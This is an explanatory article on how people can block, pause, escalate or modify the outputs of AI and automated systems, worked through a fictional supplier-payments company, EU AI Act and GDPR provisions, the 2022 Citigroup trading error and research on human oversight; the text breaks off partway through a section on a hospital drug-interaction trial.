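# Limits on human overrides of AI systems: blocking, pausing, escalating and modifying outputs within approved procedures

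## What an override is and where it acts

An override is a human act that prevents, delays, replaces or reverses what an automated system would otherwise do. Overrides are much older than AI. For example, a photographer turns off autofocus, or a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. But people now hand over decisions as well as mechanical tasks. Automated systems have graded exams and sorted job seekers. When a result looks wrong, someone has to be able to step in and know the limits of what they may do.

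Overriding is one part of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while the system is running, because a person can then still act before a decision takes effect. Most overrides belong in the time between a decision and its effect, which may be a day or a few seconds.

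In this example, a fictional company with invented figures has handed its supplier payments to an AI system. The fraud it has to worry about happens to real companies.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 10,000. The AI system reads it, finds the matching purchase order and produces an output, in this case an instruction to approve the invoice and pay that sum to a specified account. An output is whatever the system produces at one step, so in other settings it might be a score or a draft message. Software turns the output into a payment order, which goes to the bank, and the bank moves the money. The whole chain, from the invoice to the money arriving in the account, is the decision pipeline.

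Now suppose the invoice names a bank account that the company has never paid before. The supplier may have changed banks, or the invoice may be part of a common fraud that investigators call business email compromise, in which someone poses as a supplier, or breaks into the supplier's mailbox, and emails new payment details. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of internet crime complaints, records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025 and losses of about $3.05 billion.

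The company has therefore decided in advance that a new account opens a case. Such a condition is called a trigger, and a person noticing something odd can also be one. European banks offer a ready-made trigger, the verification-of-payee service. According to the ECB (the euro area's central bank), this service compares the account number with the name of the intended payee and returns "match", "close match", "no match" or "other" before the payer initiates the payment. Here it returns "no match". The software holds the order and sends the case to the operator, the person the company has authorised to override once a trigger has fired. She sees the invoice, the old and new account numbers and the failed check, and either releases the order or stops it.

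An output that is allowed through passes the commit point, the moment when it takes effect and stopping it is no longer enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through other software as well as answering questions. For practical purposes, Tallam defines the commit point as the last point at which one can stop an action without having to compensate for it.

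Where that point falls depends on how the company pays. If it sends its orders in one evening batch, the operator has until the evening, but with an instant transfer she has almost no time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), on instant transfers in euro, gives the payer's bank ten seconds from receiving the order to tell the payer whether the money has reached the payee's account, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that the US Federal Reserve, which runs the instant payment service FedNow, has acknowledged that real-time, irrevocable payments can make fraud harder to detect and prevent.

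Before the commit point, refusing a payment means changing an entry in the company's own software. No money has moved, and nobody outside the company has to do anything. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software with robotics. A denied action in software leaves no physical residue, whereas a robot that has dropped an object or collided with something has already changed its surroundings. In the paper's simulated trials, a separate control layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of problems that arose during execution. These figures measure different kinds of fault and come from simulated robots, not invoice processing, so they lend only modest support to the general point that early overrides are easier.

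After the commit point, the company quickly needs help from its own bank, the recipient's bank and possibly the police. In 2025 the FBI team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers started 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million frozen, or 58%. If anything, this rate overstates a victim's chances of recovering money, because frozen money has not yet been returned and the count covers only cases in which the team started the process. Recovery can also depend on luck. In one case the FBI describes, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster, and their attorneys made no progress with the receiving bank, but the full sum happened to still be in the account when the FBI's request arrived.

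Some actions can't be undone, and Tallam gives the example of sending an email. Tallam proposes that companies sort actions beforehand into reversible and irreversible ones, and require explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones.

The commit point is the last chance to stop a payment easily, but not always the best one. Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's work where a control could intervene, starting when the agent forms a plan. Existing systems mostly intervene at the commit point, where a control has less information about the action's purpose, according to Tallam. Our company could do better by checking the new account number when it first enters the supplier's record, before any payment order exists.

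In the example, sending a bad payment costs the company 10,000, assuming the money is never recovered. Refusing a good payment costs 200, for the late fee and the work of doing it again, and delaying one costs 5 per hour. Refusing or delaying a bad payment costs nothing. Sending one bad payment therefore costs as much as refusing fifty good ones, though how far that favours refusal depends on how many of the doubtful payments are bad.

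### Block, pause, escalate, modify

To *block* an output is to reject it so that it does not take effect. For example, if the operator rejects a payment to a new account, the invoice stays unpaid until someone starts the payment again. The person who encounters a soft block can lift it, perhaps by confirming that they have read a warning, but they cannot lift a hard block.

To *pause* is to hold one output, or the whole system, until a stated condition is met or a time limit runs out. The operator might hold the payment until four o'clock, or until the supplier confirms the new account in a call to a phone number the company already had. A hold with neither a condition nor a time limit is a block, even if it is called a pause.

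To *escalate* is to pass the decision to a person or body with more authority. The operator sends the case to the finance director, and the payment stays on hold meanwhile. So an escalation normally includes a pause, but it also changes who decides.

To *modify* an output is to let it proceed in changed form. The operator replaces the new account number with the old one and releases the payment. Unlike blocking, which leaves the money where it was, modifying sends it to an account the operator chose.

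Tallam's proposal uses "pause", "escalate" and "modify" in much the same senses, and treats simply allowing or refusing an action as the most basic cases of a larger set that also includes narrowing an agent's permissions, deferring an action and rolling it back. It differs in that the control software can itself make a modification, and the agent then carries on as if the changed version had been its own. A company that used this design for payments would need to log both versions to tell the AI system's mistakes from its operators' corrections.

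Overriding one output is different from stopping the system, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, lists the two powers separately. A person overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular situation, or can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the system can stay stopped without causing new harm. For the payment system, that would mean no half-sent batch and some way for staff to pay urgent bills by hand.

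Stopping everything also delays the good payments. With 300 good payments in the queue, the delay costs 1,500 an hour. An operator has no reason to incur that cost over a single suspect invoice, but may well have one after finding the same unfamiliar account on forty invoices from different suppliers.

### Approving each output, or watching

The operator may have to approve each payment before it goes out, or she may only supervise and step in to stop one. While she is at lunch, payments wait in the first case but keep going out in the second.

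*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels, named after the user's role. Near the top is the "approver", whom the agent consults only on consequential actions, and above that is the "observer", who monitors the agent and has an emergency off switch. (Their "operator", confusingly, is a user who directs all the work.) They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. On that view, the same payment system could be designed for either an approver or an observer.

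Evidence from programming suggests that requiring a person to approve every output is a weak safeguard. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

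Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, the decline over a session is worrying for anyone who plans to have a clerk approve 300 payments a day. People may pay more attention to larger, less frequent questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests, though this may be because plans contain more to object to.

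Experienced users seem to move towards supervision on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Interrupting more often does not necessarily mean interrupting well, but the pattern suggests that people can stop approving each step and still pay attention.

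Supervision works only if the operator has time to intervene. Nobody watching a screen will reliably catch a transfer that completes in ten seconds. If the company wants its operator to supervise instant payments, it has to add a delay before the commit point.

Most arrangements will let some actions proceed and hold others for approval. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so someone can let Claude read their calendar but require approval for invitations. Our company lets ordinary payments go out under supervision and holds any payment that sets off a trigger until the operator decides.

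### Too little power, or too much

An organisation can easily appoint an operator who can't change anything. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. A payments operator who can see the failed check but cannot hold the order is in the same position. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, advisers in the public employment service did have formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

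If the operator can do whatever she thinks right, including sending any payment to any account, the company has a second decision-maker alongside the AI system, and probably one whom nobody has tested. The company may have run the AI system on thousands of old invoices before switching it on. It is much less likely to have planted false invoices among the operator's cases to see how many she catches, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that she could catch too few. A fraudster who can't get past the AI system would then only need to persuade her.

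The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Laux that organisations should have narrowly defined oversight mandates and disclose the results of tests of how well their oversight performs. For the payments company, a narrow mandate takes the form of approved procedures, which are written responses authorised in advance that specify who may do what, under which conditions and for how long. These procedures must let the operator stop the 10,000 from going to a stranger's account without letting her send it to another one.

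## Deciding in advance what the operator may do

An operator who has to stop a payment may have only minutes to do it, and she shouldn't have to spend them working out whether she has the authority. An organisation can settle that beforehand by writing down, for each trigger, which actions she may take, how long she has and what she must record.

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, includes the principle that a named person can pause, disable, override or roll back any AI component in live use. The model also has services set some triggers before launch. For example, a service that helps decide who is eligible for benefits must pause if its accuracy on test cases falls below 92%. But the general principle alone wouldn't help our operator much, because she also needs to know which power to use in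 which situation.

### The authority table

For the payment system, a first version might look like this. The time limits are invented, like the company's other figures.

| Trigger | Permitted actions | Role | Time limit | Required record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice names a new account, or the payee check returns "no match" | Hold; block; release once the supplier has confirmed the account by phone | Operator | Four hours, then the case goes to the finance director | Both account numbers, the check result, the phone number used, who answered, the decision |
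| The operator notices something wrong that no other row covers | Hold and escalate | Operator | Escalate within one hour | One sentence on what looked wrong |
| Invoices from three or more suppliers name the same new account | Stop the whole system | Operator stops it; only the finance director restarts it | Director reviews the stop within one hour | Time of the stop, the invoices concerned, how many payments are waiting |
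| A supplier complains that the system refused a valid invoice | Escalate; approve or confirm the refusal | Operator escalates; finance director decides | One working day | The invoice, the system's reason, the director's decision and reason |
| A supplier's account number needs changing | Change the supplier's record | Purchasing clerk enters the change; finance director confirms it | Before the next payment to that supplier | Old and new numbers, the evidence, both names |
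| A bad payment has already left the bank | Ask the bank to recall it | Operator, who also tells the finance director | At once | Time of the call, the bank's reference number |

The operator can hold a payment on suspicion alone but can release one to a new account only after a phone call, because holding a good payment for four hours costs the company 20, while releasing a bad one costs 10,000. She cannot change an account number, because someone who could both change the number and release the payment could send the money anywhere.

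The time limits keep a hold from becoming a block that nobody decided on. Holding a good payment costs 5 an hour, so after 40 hours it has cost as much as refusing the payment would. A four-hour limit gives her time to reach the supplier at a fairly low cost. The company also has to decide what happens when a limit runs out. In this version, the payment stays on hold and the finance director has to deal with it. If the software released the payment instead, it could go out without anyone approving it because the operator was off sick.

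The second row is important because whoever writes the table can't foresee every kind of fraud, so the operator needs to be able to act on something that simply looks wrong. The company can leave the triggers open and still limit the operator to a fixed list of actions. If she thinks an action outside the list is needed, she has to use the exception procedure, which has its own rules.

Companies often get the role column wrong. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows whom the operator reports to, but not whether she is allowed to hold a payment.

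### What European law requires

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, migration and some biometric identification. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so our company would probably be using these rules only as a model. If it used a similar system to sort job applicants, the rules would bind it, even if it added an operator. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exclude them from the category.

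Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. They must supply it so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first three are understanding what the system can and can't do, staying aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, and interpreting the output correctly. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, reprints the full text of the article in a guide for companies.

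The other two concern the power to act. Point (d) covers disregarding, overriding or reversing an output "in any particular situation", or choosing not to use the system, and point (e) covers stopping it. The Act doesn't define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". On an ordinary reading, our operator disregards an output when she blocks a payment, the finance director overrides one when he pays an invoice the system refused, and anyone who gets the bank to return the money reverses one.

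Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore block action by declining to confirm the match, as under our company's rule for changing account numbers. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm, so the exception removes much of the protection.

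The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure that they follow the system's instructions for use, and they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The payment company's table would need a row for this decision, which would belong to someone well above the operator. Deployers must also keep the system's logs, which affects what the last column of the table has to capture.

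None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

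The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The stricter duty concerning overseers remains in Article 26, which still requires them to have competence, training and authority, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

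Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

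Most of our company's suppliers are companies, which Article 22 doesn't protect, but some may be freelancers. If the system refused a translator's invoice and she lost a month's income, she might have a claim. So the fourth row of the table, for refused invoices, is a legal precaution as well as a courtesy to suppliers.

The UK has been loosening its own version of this rule. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while Parliament was still considering the bill, reported that it would permit solely automated decisions much more widely, provided that people could make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. If organisations can automate more decisions and offer human review afterwards, the value of that safeguard depends largely on what the reviewer is able to do.

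### Closed lists in other fields

Driverless cars are a good comparison because nobody wants a remote worker to steer one using delayed video. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas, and defines the supervisor as someone who can deactivate the vehicle and release a manoeuvre.

The second power works roughly as follows. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could get past only by breaking a traffic rule. The car stops in a safe condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to release the manoeuvre. The car must still check the instruction, and must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone. The supervisor's power to stop the car is unconditional.

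Waymo, the American robotaxi company, describes its remote assistance in similar terms. A car in an unclear situation can send a question to a remote worker, who might tell it that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that the worker doesn't drive and that the car can disregard the suggestion. The company has an interest in showing that its cars drive themselves, but the design makes sense because the car has a live view of the traffic and the worker may see it after a delay.

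Software for AI agents can attach the list of permitted responses to individual actions. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets developers decide for each tool whether a human reviewer may approve, edit or reject the agent's proposed use of it. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email. A developer might allow all three responses for writing a file, but only approval or rejection for running a database command.

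Our company could use the same feature to enforce its table. The operator could edit the agent's draft emails to suppliers but only approve or reject its proposed payments, and the screen would have no field for entering another account number. This is safer than a written rule against changing account numbers, since a persuasive caller can talk someone into breaking a rule. It doesn't make the approval itself safer, though, and the software can't verify that she made the phone call.

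### The case for a narrow mandate

The argument for restricting operators in this way applies even if they are no more careless than most people. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) starts from evidence that people are unreliable overseers, because they may lack skill or have bad incentives. An organisation can't count on finding better people. Laux therefore borrows from democracies, which limit each office's powers, make its holders give reasons and let others review what they do, rather than relying on ministers to be trustworthy. He wants institutions to build the same distrust into the oversight of AI, and one of the principles he proposes is "limited competence", meaning restricted powers. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reads Laux as moving attention from the individual reviewer to the institution around them.

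The operator at our company could have an incentive to release too many payments, even if she were excellent at spotting fraud. Suppliers complain when she holds a good payment, and their complaints reach her manager the same day. If she releases a bad one, the loss may not come to light for weeks, and the fraudster will get most of the blame. Requiring a phone call before release doesn't remove that incentive, but it makes it harder for her to act on it unnoticed.

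Narrow mandates are also easier to test. The company can plant twenty false invoices with new account numbers and count how many the operator holds. It would struggle to test an instruction to "ensure that payments are appropriate", because two sensible managers could disagree about whether the operator had followed it.

How narrow the operator's mandate should be depends on what she is there for. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues, who found that organisations put people into automated processes for different purposes, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility or adding friction. An operator who is there to slow down suspicious payments needs little more than the power to hold them. If the company also expects her to correct wrongful refusals, it has to give her the power to pay or a quick route to someone who has it.

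### Whether limits make oversight symbolic

A table like this could let management claim that a human is in control while ensuring that she can change very little. Outside advisers on the algorithm that moderated English school grades in 2020, for example, had no power over how the regulator applied it. Our operator can always stop a payment, but a company could still write a respectable-looking table that left its operator with almost no power in practice. It might set a trigger so high that it hardly ever fires, or send every escalation to a director who never answers.

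The Polish system for profiling job seekers is a harder case for the critic. Its categories affected what help people could get. Advisers had formal authority to override the system, which is more than our operator has over an account number, but their working conditions and some of their managers made this hard to do.

Broad powers did not prevent symbolic oversight in Poland. Advisers lacked, among other things, the kind of guidance an authority table provides. A table might have helped an adviser who hesitated because she didn't know when to intervene. It wouldn't have given her more time per case, and unless someone higher up enforced it, a manager could still have forbidden overrides.

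The EDPS describes a similar pattern at Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 began using a tool to assess whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the officers were deferring, because the tool may often have been right. But the EDPS suggests that people with full authority might hold back because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be correct. A written trigger could help. An operator who holds a legitimate payment because the payee check returned "no match" can point to the first row of the table instead of having to defend her own judgement.

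Ben Green's critique is more fundamental and applies to both broad and narrow mandates. Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. According to Crick's summary, he argues that such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. If he is right, defining the operator's powers more carefully won't make her better at spotting a false invoice, and a neat table of those powers might even make things worse by reassuring the board. Green would make agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. A narrow mandate doesn't show this by itself, but it gives the agency something definite to test.

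The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised the same worry in a report of 14 September 2026. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the committee's view that a "human in the loop" should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the output properly. The committee wants the government to write this into the UK's data protection rules, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. These recommendations have had little effect so far. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for the government's response passed without any commitments.

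Even with a narrow mandate, our operator could have both information and independence. The case file gives her the information, and she gets confirmation from the supplier, not the AI system. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on her view within the time available, a condition the committee's wording leaves out. The first row of the table does well on that test for payments in an evening batch but fails for instant transfers, unless the company delays them.

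The company may be unable to get some information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, looked at hiring systems whose makers had built them on another company's general-purpose model. If the model's developer doesn't disclose enough about it, people using the finished system may struggle to oversee it meaningfully. Full power to change a ranking is of little use to an operator who can't find out why the system ranked one applicant above another.

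### Does a limited operator satisfy the law?

Suppose the company did fall under the AI Act, and its operator could always stop or escalate a payment but never change one. Several parts of the Act suggest that this could be enough. Article 14 requires overseers to have certain abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It also refers to overseers in the plural, so perhaps the operator can have the power to disregard an output while the finance director has the power to override it. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements oversight. The two-person rule for biometric matches shows that the Act can even require an overseer who can't let an output through alone.

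Other wording supports giving the operator more discretion. "In any particular situation" is hard to reconcile with letting the operator act only on listed triggers, which is another reason to have the open-ended second row. "Override or reverse" seems to go further than stopping. The deployer's freedom to organise is also limited, because it concerns the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions assume an overseer who can correct outputs, the deployer can't simply take that power away from everyone.

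The power to stop is also less useful where doing nothing causes harm. With a smart insulin pump, one of the examples in AESIA's guide, someone who could only block a wrong dose would leave the patient without insulin. Similarly, when a system wrongly refuses an invoice or turns down a job applicant, stopping the output doesn't help the person affected, who needs someone able to reverse the decision.

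Data protection law bears on this most directly. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, wrote in its guidelines on automated decision-making that human involvement has to be more than token and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An operator who can only escalate a translator's refused invoice doesn't have that authority, but the finance director does. So the arrangement seems defensible as long as the director receives the case and reviews it properly. If the case waits in a queue for three weeks, the company would find it much harder to argue that the translator had obtained human intervention.

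The AI Act leaves open whether a company may divide the powers in Article 14 between several people, and how quickly the person with the wider powers must respond. Punzi and colleagues find that the Act generally imposes detailed obligations with limited guidance on how to carry them out. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which may settle some of this in practice. They probably won't settle it in law, because the European Commission's earlier *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the court does, a company that relies on escalation would be wise to record how quickly the finance director answers and how often he overrules the system.

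## Blocking an output and pausing the system

The operator at our payments company can hold any payment she has doubts about, and in one situation she can stop the whole system. These powers are of little use if they stop the wrong things or if people can click past them. An effective stop can also keep people from something they need, as happened at two American hospitals.

### How much to stop

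Suppose the operator sees an invoice with an account number from a recent fraud warning. She can block that payment, but she might also want to hold every payment to a new account, or everything a particular purchasing clerk has entered, in case somebody has stolen his login.

How much to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A single forged invoice calls for a single block. If a fraudster has broken into a supplier's mailbox, all of that supplier's invoices are suspect, including the ones that look normal. If the AI system has started misreading account numbers, any payment could be wrong and she should stop everything.

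Often she won't know yet which of these has happened. In that case, holding one class of payments is a useful compromise. If 12 of the 300 payments in the queue go to new accounts, holding those 12 costs at most 60 an hour, compared with up to 1,500 for the whole queue. The company's authority table doesn't allow this yet and needs another row, because it goes straight from single payments to the whole system.

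European financial law already requires both partial and complete stops for trading algorithms, which send orders to buy and sell shares with little or no human involvement. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the exchanges and other venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel only the orders of one faulty algorithm.

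The power covers only unexecuted orders. A firm can withdraw a sell order that is waiting at an exchange, but not after a buyer has accepted it, because the firm has then sold the shares and the order has passed its commit point.

Our company would need similar records. Its software must store the clerk's name with each payment so that the company can put every payment from one clerk on hold. The company should also check which payments a stop would cover, because some orders may already be at the bank, dated for tomorrow, and switching off the AI system would not cancel them.

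### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

In 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the London trading firm of the American bank Citigroup, meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two regulators investigated. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives the fullest account, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, adds some details. The trader made the error, and the trading algorithm that received the order worked as Citigroup expected, but the case is useful here because many blocks and warnings stood between the order and the market.

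On a UK bank holiday, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. The trader tried to offset part of Citigroup's resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares, which is a set of orders sent together. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar amount. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

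The trader did check the total, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was also down, and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number, so the trader carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down, and that one click lifted every soft block. The hard blocks stayed in place and stopped 58 of the basket's 349 orders.

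The trader then clicked OK in a second, final confirmation box, which showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

Citigroup's electronic trading system rejected seven more orders and passed the rest to an algorithm, which began selling the shares in small portions, meaning to spread the sales over the whole day. Other automatic controls suspended most of the orders while the algorithm was selling.

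| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | None | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| The trader cancels the basket at 09:10:30 | All that remained | All that remained | $1.4 billion already sold |

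Controls had therefore stopped about $255 billion before the algorithm received anything. The rows do not add up exactly because the regulators' figures are rounded.

The staff who should have noticed the rest did not. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A separate team's monitoring software filtered out nearly all the alerts it should have shown, and the team emailed a warning at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

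The trader discovered the mistake after checking the firm's risk position at 09:07 and needed several attempts to cancel. By then one European share index had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the incident, and the two regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

### What the blocks missed

The FCA's notice describes two hard-block rules, while the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711 warnings. One rule blocked any single order worth more than $2 billion, and the other blocked any single order for more than 200 million shares. An order that broke both rules could be counted twice, which would explain how 58 orders produced 65 alerts. An auditor should ask for both the number of rules and the number of alerts, since 65 alerts sound like much more protection than two rules.

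Both rules applied to one order at a time. Citigroup had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. According to the FCA, a basket limit would have cancelled every order and prevented the incident. Eleven days afterwards, Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London. It had already cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

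Even the new basket limit catches only enormous mistakes. A trader who meant to sell $58 million could still enter $3 billion and stay within the limit. A hard block has to allow the largest trade that might be legitimate, so soft blocks have to catch the smaller mistakes.

Citigroup's soft blocks were badly designed. The pop-up mixed them with the hard blocks and let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings together. The warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. But a clearer list might not have stopped the trade, because the trader also clicked past the final confirmation, which was short and showed the correct total.

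A better soft block would require the person to enter information. The software could ask the trader to type the expected total in dollars, then compare it with the actual total and refuse to continue if the two were far apart. Our company could do the same when the operator releases a batch of payments. Typing a number takes a few seconds, and she can't do it by clicking OK out of habit.

Staff had also weakened one of the controls that suspended orders during trading. It halted sales of a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident, and at 15% the control suspended only eight orders. Staff may well have had good reason to loosen it, but they should have given the change an end date.

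### When the control itself fails

Missing data affected two of Citigroup's controls that morning. The soft limit on the basket's total value triggered a warning, but only that the value could not be found "due to lack of market data", and the trader could override it like any other warning. The trading system, however, rejected seven orders because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. Engineers say that a control fails open if its failure lets things through, and fails closed if its failure stops them.

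Tallam proposes that controls on AI agents should fail closed. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it has carried out its function, so a broken control that gives no response blocks the action. Tallam takes the idea from "fail-safe defaults", a principle of computer security that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the 1970s.

For our company, failing closed means treating a missing answer from the payee check as if it were "no match". The company can limit the disruption by continuing to pay accounts it has safely paid before and holding only payments to new ones. If the outage lasts all day, though, held payments will pile up, suppliers will ask about them, and the operator may be tempted to release some without calling anyone. So the company should decide beforehand who will help her with the phone calls. Failing closed is the wrong choice where doing nothing is dangerous,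 as with an insulin pump.

The control also depends on someone being available to use it, even when the operator is on leave. The European Commission regulation requires a firm's compliance staff to have access to the kill function at all times, or to be in contact with someone who has it. A small company could meet the same standard by naming a deputy for the operator and occasionally phoning to check that the deputy can be reached.

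Being able to reach the right person doesn't help if nobody realises there is anything to stop. For about the first ten minutes of the Citigroup incident, no one at the firm connected the falling market with its own orders. The monitoring screen showed that all 284 alerts came from one desk and one trader, which is the information a kill function depends on, but the person covering the screen didn't act on it.

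### Blocks that are too firm

A randomised trial in Philadelphia, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, gives managers good reason to be careful about making every block a hard one, even if the Citigroup case makes that appealing.

Hospital software warns doctors about bad drug interactions so often that many stop paying attention. Strom's team chose a combination that really is dangerous. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the new software blocked an order for both drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed them. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop", but strictly speaking it was a soft block because clinicians could lift it.

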